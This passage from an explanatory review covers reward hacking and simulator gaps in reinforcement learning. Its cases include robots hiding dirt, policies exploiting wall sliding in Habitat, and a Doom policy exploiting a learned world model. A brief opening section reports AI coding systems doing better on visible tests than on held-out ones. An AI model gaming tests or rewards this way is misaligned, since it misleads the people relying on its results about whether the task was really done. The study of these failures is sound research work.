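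Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grow. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in software writing. Its experimenters showed AI coding systems one set of tests for their programs and held back another. Nearly all the systems did well on the visible tests, but those that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had a smaller gap between their scores on the two sets, though the gap never reached zero. Coding systems receive a written specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the trend partly to stronger models being better at working out what the tests are meant to check. A network that controls a car has no such specification, so extra capacity can only help it find a higher reward. The earlier result from Pan and colleagues is therefore probably the better guide for such controllers.

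### The size of the losses, and who decides what counts as one

*Correlated Proxies* gives figures for three of these environments, including figures for the reference behaviours it calls base policies. All the true rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better. Each figure for a trained policy is the median of five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss ÷ possible gain |
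|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |

The last column divides the loss from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured against the base policy, so that environments with different units can be compared. The traffic figure has no natural upper limit because a car stopped on the ramp adds waiting time until the run ends.

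These losses depend on a "true" reward that the experimenters also wrote, as the glucose simulator shows. Pan and colleagues used medical risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective, taking the view of a patient who struggles to pay for treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* instead uses health as the true objective and a proxy that emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy that spends more to keep the patient safer could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other.

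The epidemic result is open to a similar objection. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed only because the true reward also penalized the political damage of imposing rules before the public could see signs of an outbreak. Some health officials would prefer that policy. The other three harmful proxies come from the traffic simulator, and in the merge case, at least, probably no one would defend the result.

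### Detecting the policies that went wrong

Checking that the proxy and true rewards are correlated gives little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, early in training and again when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was weaker in the trained policies but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the merge case with average speed as the proxy.

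They also tested automatic detectors that do not need the true reward. Each detector uses a trusted policy, which a person has checked and found acceptable though not outstanding. At intervals during a run of the unknown policy, the detector compares the actions the two policies would probably take in the same situation. It combines the differences into one score, and a high score suggests that something is wrong.

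The test set contained 74 policies from five of the traffic and epidemic tasks. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of them problematic based on their true reward. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. In the merge case with average speed, two of them were close to guessing (53% and 55%) and the third scored 71%. The third detector also scored highest on the epidemic task, at 88%, but scored only 57% on the task with the wrong scope, where the other two scored 75%.

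A team with a new task would not know which detector to trust, and the scores are rough. The smallest task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so ranking one more of the 21 pairs correctly raises the AUROC by almost five points. The approach is also limited because an excellent new policy may act very differently from a mediocre trusted one.

Researchers have since used these environments to test training methods, for example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

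### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a faulty reward into a gridworld small enough that nearly every point can be accounted for. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the robot is rewarded during training when this count increases. The true objective counts only the units of dirt that reach the bin.

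Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and scored 24.0 on the sensor with no deliveries. The other cleaned as intended and scored 23.9 with an average of 3.6 deliveries. The proxy scores were nearly identical, but covering takes one action while a delivery takes a whole trip, so a learning program is likely to find covering first.

The program that trained on the proxy alone ended with a sensor score of 23 and no deliveries. That score sounds close to perfect, but an untouched grid already scores 20. Three of the four dirty cells had disappeared from the sensor's view and none of the dirt had reached the bin, a reward gap of 75 percentage points. (Osei's separate tally for this run counts two cells, which would make the gap 50 points.)

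Osei then trained a second program with a penalty of 2 points for each use of a rug, and the same penalty if the robot was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The penalty targets the gap exactly. Any dirt that the sensor no longer sees is under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot, so:

increase in sensor score = deliveries + penalised events

The second program also scored 23 on the sensor, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four units. The gap fell to 25 points. Osei writes that the robot no longer abandoned dirt, but the tally includes one penalised event in its final run. The robot had covered nothing, so it must still have been carrying a unit.

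The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second program trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first program. Osei also trained both programs on a single layout and already knew both exploits when designing the penalty, an advantage that an engineer facing an unfamiliar loophole would not have.

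### Bonuses planted in simulated robots

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used the same design with three standard simulated robots and ten random seeds for each. Reacher, a jointed arm that should move its tip to a target, received a one-time bonus of 50 points if the tip stayed in a small region, a hidden "button", for 15 consecutive steps. Ant, a four-legged robot that should run forwards, received a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the force exceeded 400 and the robot was moving fast enough. This bonus imitated a motion sensor that fails under hard impacts. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, received a point for every millimetre that its front tip dropped below a reference height, but only when the tip was at least 230 millimetres below that height and the robot was running fast.

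Policies trained with the standard method learned to pursue the bonuses. In Reacher, they consistently found the button once a target happened to lie inside the region. In Ant, policies trained with the bonus ran worse than those trained without it, and Opryshko and colleagues suggest that gaits with such hard impacts are too unstable to learn well. Their training method, which rejects experience predicted to steer the policy away from the objective it has already learned, performed about as well as training without the bonus.

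A simpler control did equally well on all three robots. It fitted a model of the reward to data from random movements and trained on that model from then on. Random movements almost never trigger the bonuses, so the model never learned about them. This worked because the planted faults were separate from the ordinary reward and hard to reach by accident. It would not fix a proxy such as average speed, where the fault is in the ordinary reward itself.

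### Faults chosen to be exploitable

The bonuses were also very large. Ant earned at least 4,000 extra points for each qualifying step and HalfCheetah at least 230, while running at the required speeds normally earns only a few points a step. Experimenters have good reason to plant a tempting fault, because an experiment in which nothing goes wrong can't test a remedy. But the frequency of reward hacking in such experiments reflects their choices, so it can't be used to estimate how often engineers' rewards fail. The same is true of Pan and colleagues' five out of nine.

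Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, varied how faulty the reward was across 600 training runs, using five environments of their own and every combination of high and low settings for three properties of the reward. They report 31.2% less hacking when the proxy matched the true objective closely, 18.7% less when rewards came frequently, and 9.4% more when the formula was complex. The first result partly follows from how they measured hacking, because some of their automatic detectors look for divergence between the proxy and the true reward. The second is more interesting because frequent rewards for progress caused several of the failures in the case reports, but it needs a test with independent labels.

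Real mistakes also provide evidence. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes two made while training a simulated humanoid. For walking on rough ground, Bora had removed the penalty for turning the waist, because the penalty came from the configuration of a different robot, which turns at the hips. The waist then stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. The training logs nevertheless showed a higher reward than for the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8% of cases against 5.3%). The two rewards are not strictly comparable, because removing a penalty can raise the total by itself, but the lower fall rate also made the faulty policy look better.

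The second mistake was in the reward for standing still. When the commanded speed was zero, the robot received a reward of exp(−v²/0.25), where v is its actual speed in metres per second. This formula is almost flat near zero, so the robot still received 85% of the maximum at 0.2 metres per second. Creeping forwards probably made balancing slightly easier, and the robot crept whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Both examples come from one continuous series of training runs, so they are closer to well-measured case reports than to controlled experiments.

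### An existing reward model on a real arm

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a reward fault that nobody had planted, and they included a proper control. They tested Robometer, an existing neural network that uses camera images of a robot to estimate whether it has carried out an instruction. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained five policies on Robometer's scores and five on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, using the same starting policy and training method for all ten.

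| Outcome in simulation | Before training | After training on Robometer | After training on the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it caused the extra errors.

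Robometer gave successful runs an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61. The average over all runs was only 0.32, because most failed runs achieved very little and scored low. Training moves a policy towards behaviour that scores higher than the behaviour it replaces, so successes and wrong-drawer runs both became more common. The usual check of a reward model, its AUROC for separating successes from all failures, would not have revealed this problem, because Robometer's was 85%. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer runs was 54%, barely better than guessing.

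Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict errors in a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. They therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements, the one where a similar-looking decoy occupied the favoured position. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Because the prediction was made in advance, this result supports the explanation much more strongly than if the explanation had been fitted afterwards.

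The other experiments measured both rewards inside a simulator, so they can show a reward gap but not a simulator gap. Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%. Training on Robometer therefore raised the wrong-drawer rate by about 16 percentage points on the arm, compared with 11 in simulation. With so few trials, the difference between these increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that moving to hardware removed the fault. Success rose by about 7 points on the arm, compared with 10 in simulation.

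## Simulated scores compared with robots and with corrected simulators

Researchers measure a simulator gap by running the same policy again, either on a real robot or in the simulator after correcting a known fault. They have made both comparisons for Habitat, the simulator of building interiors in which policies learned to slide along walls.

### Nine policies in a room and its replica

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a policy that outperforms another in simulation also outperforms it on a robot. In their task, the robot starts in a room it has never seen and receives the distance and direction to a goal. At each step it moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees or stops. A trip succeeds if the robot stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

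The researchers trained nine policies in the Habitat simulator by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps, in 72 scanned interiors. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. The researchers then placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They tested each policy on 15 different trips, running each trip three times in the laboratory on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and three times in the simulated replica. This made 810 runs, and the 405 on the robot took 40.5 hours. Because the layouts, starting points and goals matched, any difference in score had to come from the simulator's images, its model of movement, or luck.

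The team scored the runs in two ways. One was the success rate. The other was SPL, short for success weighted by path length:

SPL = average over all trips of (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) × (shortest route ÷ route taken)

A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

The replica first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition that ranked policies only in simulation, with adjustments to match LoCoBot's size, camera and movements. Nearly all the policies succeeded on almost every trip in the replica, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

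One cause was sliding, Habitat's default of moving a simulated robot along a wall when it drives into the wall at an angle. Many simulators and game engines do this to make steering smoother for human players, but LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. The policies learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, and Habitat measured each such step as a straight line, even where the line cut through a wall. Kadian and colleagues retested the same nine policies in the replica with sliding switched off.

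### What the correlation measures

To summarise how well the simulator predicted the robot results, Kadian and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between simulated scores s and real scores r, which they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient:

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ÷ √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Each i is one policy, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all nine. The correlation is 1 if the plotted policies lie on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if a straight line does not help predict the real scores from the simulated ones.

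A correlation between simulated and real scores does not measure inflation, because adding 0.3 to every simulated score would leave it unchanged. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated minus real success. A correlation also does not show how far apart the real scores are when the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026) and several other recent studies measure this with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real score difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies.

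The table applies these measures to the nine navigation policies. The last two rows are calculated from the average SPL published for each policy.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean bias error for SPL | +0.10 | −0.05 |
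| Mean maximum rank violation for SPL | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With sliding on, the replica overstated the average SPL by 0.10 (0.67 against 0.57 on the robot). With sliding off, it slightly understated it.

The correlation of 0.18 makes the simulator look worse than the other rows do. Sliding made the test so easy that almost every policy succeeded almost every time, and the small differences left in success rate were largely luck, so they couldn't correlate strongly with anything. SPL still separated the policies under the same settings, and its correlation was 0.603.

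Some of the rank reversals may also be due to chance. A policy with a colour camera outscored one with a depth camera by 0.80 to 0.70 in the replica, but scored 0.61 against 0.64 on the robot. Each policy made only 45 trips on the robot, so a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and repeating the trips could easily reverse a difference of 0.03.

### Which setting made the difference

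Kadian and colleagues found the better settings by testing sliding on and off at each of 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, 22 combinations in all. Neither the best combination nor the challenge settings included movement error, so the two columns of the table differ only in whether sliding was on.

The effects of the two settings are harder to separate in training. The three policies trained with sliding had no movement error, while the six trained without sliding had moderate or high movement error, so a difference between these groups could come from either setting.

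The improved figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the team used the same nine sets of robot results both to choose the best of the 22 combinations and to report how well it agreed with the robot. This is the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described, applied to simulators instead of policies. The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on only nine policies. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Testing new policies on the robot would have been a fairer check of the new settings.

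The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how much of the inflation came from exploitation. Policies that had never trained with sliding could not have learned to rely on it, so any gain they got from it in the test came from ordinary simulator error.

| Average SPL | Tested with sliding | Tested without sliding | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory replica, trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
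| Laboratory replica, trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Other scanned buildings, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Other scanned buildings, trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

In both settings, the policies trained without sliding lost about two thirds as much as those trained with it. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from the simulator letting any policy off too lightly after a collision, and perhaps a third from policies learning to exploit this. The estimate is rough because it compares three policies with six, and the two groups also differed in movement error.

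On the robot, the three policies trained with sliding had a mean SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. These averages do not support Kadian and colleagues' statement that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, though the three policies may well have got stuck on particular trips. The clearest harm from sliding was that it made the simulator less useful as a test.

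### The same setting in 2025

Five years later, sliding was still on by default in Habitat. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) checked the public code of six navigation methods and found that all but FGPrompt switched sliding off. They ran FGPrompt's code and confirmed that it left sliding on.

FGPrompt is trained to find the place shown in a photograph. It had attracted interest because it reported 92% success with a small network trained only by reinforcement learning. Another method, DEBiT, reported 94% with a much larger network that was first trained to estimate camera positions from pairs of images. The comparison suggested that this pretraining was hardly necessary.

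Monaci and colleagues retrained both kinds of network under identical conditions, with and without sliding. They also took the policies trained with sliding and tested them without it.

| Success rate | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained with sliding, tested without | Trained and tested without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, as in FGPrompt | 83.6% | 54.6% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 59.5% | 81.7% |

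Sliding, which was on by default, had hidden most of the benefit of the extra preparation. The small network came within 7 points of DEBiT with sliding on, but the difference was 50 points with it off.

The fall from 83.6% to 31.7% only partly reflects inflation, because the figures belong to two separately trained policies. Monaci and colleagues warn that switching sliding off also makes the task harder. A robot that hits a wall must turn to free itself and often stays stuck, so during training it rarely reaches the goal and gets little practice at recognising one. In the test without sliding, the policy trained with sliding scored 54.6%, higher than the policy trained without it (31.7%), and it reached 65.7% after further training without sliding. The 31.7% therefore partly reflects poor training, and the 29-point drop from 83.6% to 54.6% is a better measure of how much sliding inflated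 the score of a fixed policy.

The DEBiT policy that trained with sliding lost 31 points when the team switched sliding off. A DEBiT policy that trained without sliding scored 81.7%, about 9 points below the best result with sliding, so the harder task explains about 9 of the 31 points. The other 22 come from having learned to navigate where walls do not stop the robot. Most of the failed runs that ran out of time ended far from the goal with the robot stuck.

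This share of exploitation, about 70%, is much larger than the roughly one third in the laboratory study. The tasks, networks and measures differ, so neither figure is likely to hold in general. Monaci and colleagues used no robot for this comparison, which shows what happened after a known fault in the simulator was corrected. The corrected simulator may have other faults.

### One simulator or many, on two machines

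Researchers could identify the simulator's fault in the sliding case, but a policy can also fail on hardware when nobody knows which part of the simulator was wrong. Muratore and colleagues saw this with the tilting plate that balances a ball and with a cart-pole, in which a cart moves along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright.

Some policies trained in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values for friction, mass and other parameters. Others trained with domain randomisation. Each policy ran 40 times on the ball balancer, from eight starting positions, and ten times on the cart-pole. The policies from the single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed all but two trials on the ball balancer and every trial on the cart-pole. The policies from randomised simulators succeeded in most trials.

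The reward formula was the same in simulation and on hardware, and it is easy to see whether a ball is centred or a pole is upright. The collapse is therefore a simulator gap, and nearly as large as one can be. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the single simulator used the wrong friction value for the ball balancer, and they suspect that the cart-pole had a worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model. They did not test either explanation.

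The paper introduces the problem as policies exploiting a flawed simulator, but the trials can't show whether the policies did this or were just fragile. In further simulated tests, the policies from the single simulator performed worse when friction or the motor-command delay differed from its original value. A policy tuned closely to one set of values would do the same even if no simulator error had raised its score. To show exploitation, the team would have had to find a specific error that raised the policies' scores, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding.

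### Deciding when to stop training

The stopping rule Muratore and colleagues used estimates the optimality gap, a candidate policy's shortfall from the best possible policy, by comparing the candidate with reference policies. To make the estimate more reliable, the rule runs the candidate and each reference with the same starting states and sensor noise. If a reference does worse than the candidate in some simulator, the rule substitutes another reference that did better there, or counts the difference as zero if none did. It then resamples the differences many times and uses the spread of their averages to set an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is too high, training starts again with more simulators.

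Suppose the average difference is 40 points of return and the lowest 5% of the resampled averages lie below 33. The upper bound is then 2 × 40 − 33 = 47, so training stops if the threshold is 50.

The estimate is useful because its expected value equals the true optimality gap plus the simulation optimisation bias. Neither can be negative, so if the estimate is accurate and small, both must be small.

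The hardware trials support randomisation more than they support this rule. A second randomised method, EPOpt, did not use the rule, but its policies also worked on the machines in most cases. The rule also could not have detected the worn gear, because none of the simulators modelled it.

### Poor prediction with no reward to exploit

A simulator can predict real results poorly even when no policy has optimised a reward. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) examines whether simulated tests can identify the best of five neural networks that turn camera images into a compact description for a robot to act on.

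For four tasks with robot hands and arms, the policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. The policies for the robot learned from real demonstrations, and those for the simulator learned from simulated ones. None of the policies had a reward to exploit, and none was transferred from the simulator to the robot.

The team first compared the robot results with scores from CortexBench, an existing simulated benchmark with similar tasks. The correlation was −0.475, so policies with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse on the robots. The team then built simulations that matched their own tasks, cameras and numbers of demonstrations. They also tested the last version of each policy, because choosing the best version on a validation set would take too many trials on a robot. With these changes, the correlation rose to 0.895.

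Reward hacking could not have caused the correlation of −0.475, because the policies were not trained by reinforcement learning. Had they been, it would have been an obvious possible cause. The benchmark measured something different from the real tests, so a low correlation alone is not evidence of reward hacking.

The 0.895 correlation partly reflects large differences in difficulty between tasks. Each of its 20 points combines one network with one task. Reaching for a position succeeded about 90% of the time and pushing a cube about 40%, both in simulation and on the robot, so a simulator that only reproduced which tasks are hard would still get a high correlation. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates removes this effect and leaves a correlation of about 0.66, which is still useful for choosing between networks but much less impressive. The −0.475 may likewise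 reflect which tasks are hard on CortexBench more than which networks are good.

Silwal and colleagues then moved the policies that had learned from simulated demonstrations onto the robots. In simulation, these policies had reached the target position in 80–97% of runs and picked up a bottle in 70–87%. On the robot, all five failed every time at both tasks. Policies trained with reinforcement learning in Habitat for a fifth task, finding a place from a photograph, transferred much better. The best one succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and in nine of ten real ones.

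The policies with a reward to exploit were therefore the ones that still performed well after the move. This does not show that rewards protect against a simulator gap, because the navigation policies also had more varied training. They had trained for 600 million steps in 800 scanned interiors, while the arm policies had copied 30 to 150 demonstrations of one task in one scene. That variety is a more likely explanation than the training method, and it would fit the results on the ball balancer.

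### How a better reward can narrow the simulator gap

The two gaps are calculated separately, but a fault in the reward can widen the simulator gap. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *DrEureka*. They asked GPT-4, a language model, to write reward functions for training a four-legged robot to run forwards at two metres per second. GPT-4 wrote several, the system trained a policy on each in simulation, and GPT-4 then revised the most successful reward function.

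In one version, the instructions gave only the task. In the other, they added that the policy would run on a real robot, which should move its legs smoothly within the joint limits and keep its torso level, about 34 centimetres above the ground. Neither version used domain randomisation.

| Instructions to the language model | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
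| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

A team that saw only the simulated speeds would have chosen the policy that could not make the real robot walk. Under that policy, the simulated robot dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line.

This result follows from the reward formulas. The task-only reward was the sum of a speed term, exp(−(v − 2)²/2), and small penalties for jerky commands and body rotation. It did not include posture, so a dragging gait at 1.83 metres per second earned about 0.99 for speed, slightly more than the 0.96 for a proper run at 1.70. The safety version multiplied its terms, including a height term of exp(−5 × error in metres), so a torso ten centimetres too low cut the whole reward by about 39%, however fast the robot ran.

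The drop of 1.83 metres per second from simulation to robot includes a reward gap, because a person watching the simulated robot would have rejected the dragging gait. But the gait also depended on simulated contact between the hip and the floor, which did not match real contact. The missing reward terms let training drift into movements that the simulator modelled badly. Restoring those terms reduced the drop to 0.49 metres per second without any change to the simulated physics. When a policy fails on hardware, engineers may therefore need to repair the reward as well as the simulator.

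Ma and colleagues point out that the search itself makes this failure more likely. The system keeps the reward function whose policy scores best in simulation, and a policy often scores better if it strains the motors or moves unnaturally. The search therefore tends to keep reward functions without safety terms, so selection by simulated score affects reward functions as well as policies. The comparison is limited because the safety instructions changed several terms at once and the experiment compared one final reward function with one other.

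Domain randomisation closed more of the gap. When the language model chose the ranges, the average speed on the robot rose from 1.21 to 1.66 metres per second. The model had first received the limits within which an earlier policy could still run. Without those limits, 15 of 16 trained policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and the average speed was 0.09 metres per second.

### Paired studies from 2025 and 2026

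Recent paired studies mostly concern robot arms. The broadest, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), tested five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It compared three simulators with a real arm on nine tasks, using 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones. The runs varied in lighting, layout, instruction wording and objects.

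| Simulator | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.09 (wording) | 0.70 (lighting and appearance) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.24 (lighting and appearance) | 0.99 (wording) |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.67 (lighting and appearance) | 0.88 (new objects) |

The real results were the same in each comparison, so the differences come from the simulators and from chance. The effect of chance could be large, because each correlation is based on five policies. For changes in wording, one simulator ranked the five exactly as the robot did, and another had almost no predictive value. The team had fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations recorded by human operators, so reward hacking again can't explain the low correlations. A little training in REALM raised its average correlation to 0.88, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the policies had not been trained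 on the simulator's images.

Simulators built to copy a particular real scene have done better. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, with simulated and real success rates close to equal. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tracked policies through training. One toy-packing policy's success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. The team could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training, though each test used only 16 to 27 runs.

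The simulator gap can also be negative for whole policies, not just for isolated faults. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case but one, although the simulator preserved the comparison between policies. Ma and colleagues' four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. They attribute the difference to random disturbances in the simulation, which made the simulated test harder than the real one.

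The policies in these four arm studies learned from demonstrations, so a high correlation there may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, which, unlike imitation, gives a policy an incentive to seek out the simulator's errors. For example, the laboratory replica with sliding on overstated SPL by 0.08 on average for the six policies trained without sliding, and by 0.16 for the three trained with it. Checking the replica with only the first six policies would therefore have underestimated its error for the other three by half.

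## Policies trained inside learned simulators

Most of the simulators described so far compute motion from equations written by people. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what a system will do next from its recent states and the command it receives. It can simulate things that are hard to describe in equations, such as a towel being folded, but its accuracy depends on the recordings used to train it. Researchers call a rollout in such a network an imagined rollout.

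### How small prediction errors grow

Developers train the network on recordings of the real system. The network receives a recorded state and command, predicts the next state, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. During an imagined rollout there is no recording to consult, so each prediction becomes the input for the next one. Suppose each step adds an error ε in the same direction and multiplies the error already present by a. After n steps:

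total error = ε × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

After 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second, the total error is 100ε if a is 1, about 312ε if a is 1.02, and about 43ε if a is 0.98. Two networks with the same one-step accuracy can therefore differ sevenfold in total error.

A network trained on recordings of earlier controllers has to extrapolate when a new policy does something those controllers did not. Training the policy inside the network tends to lead it into situations where the network overestimates its performance, because training in any simulator favours actions that the simulator's errors make look better than they are.

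### The Doom policy and the monsters that held their fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection. In a scene from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a small policy entirely on these predictions.

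In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the predicting network's internal state as input, which they compare to having access to the game engine's memory.

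The network outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how random the samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
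| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful for it. Imagined and real scores both count time steps survived, so the differences between them come from the mismatch between the simulator and the real game.

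At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the policy failed because it had no reason to learn to dodge. The imagined monsters never fire at this setting, whatever the policy does, because sampling stays with the most likely outcome, and at any given moment a monster is more likely to hold its fire than to shoot. A policy that stood still would also have scored close to 2,100, so most of the 1,893-point difference is ordinary simulator error rather than a result of the tricks.

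More randomness narrowed the gap between imagined and real scores in two ways. The fireballs returned, which made the imagined game harder, and the tricks became unreliable, because a movement that removed a fireball on one random draw might not do so on the next. Between temperatures of 0.10 and 1.15, the gap fell by 2,067 points, with 1,168 from lower imagined scores and 899 from better play in the real game. At 1.30 the imagined game had become too hard to learn from well, and the real score fell again. Imagined scores were highest for the worst policies, so finding the best temperature required testing in the real game.

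### Recordings of a robot that never falls

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, examines the Robotic World Model, a recently published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model predicts 45 numbers describing the robot's body and joints 50 times a second, and policies train on its simulated runs of 100 steps.

The system's developers train the network on its own predictions, eight steps at a time, instead of just one step ahead. Singh compared the two methods on recordings not used in training. One-step training gave a 14% lower error after one step, but 2.6 times the error after 100 steps and 5.4 times after 368. Networks trained one step ahead amplified small errors at a rate equivalent to a = 1.012 in the formula above, while those trained eight steps ahead damped them (a = 0.991).

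Simulating recordings accurately was not enough to produce a walking policy. The developers had released 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh trained three simulators on this material, trained a policy in each, and tested the policies in a physics model of the robot. As noted earlier, these policies fell in all 80 physics episodes but in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined ones. Their imagined returns ranged from 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator had a lower imagined return, 2.1, but fell in only 10% of the test episodes.

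The lack of falls in the training data explains much of this, because a network trained without any examples of a fall has little basis for predicting one. Even when Singh supplied the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the simulators predicted the fall in 0–12% of cases. This is ordinary prediction error, and it would inflate the simulated performance of a clumsy policy that had never trained in the simulators.

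Some evidence also suggests that training drew the policies towards the faults. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. The distances are consistent with what Singh calls model exploitation, but they don't measure how much of the return came from errors in regions far from the data.

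### Better predictions and worse policies

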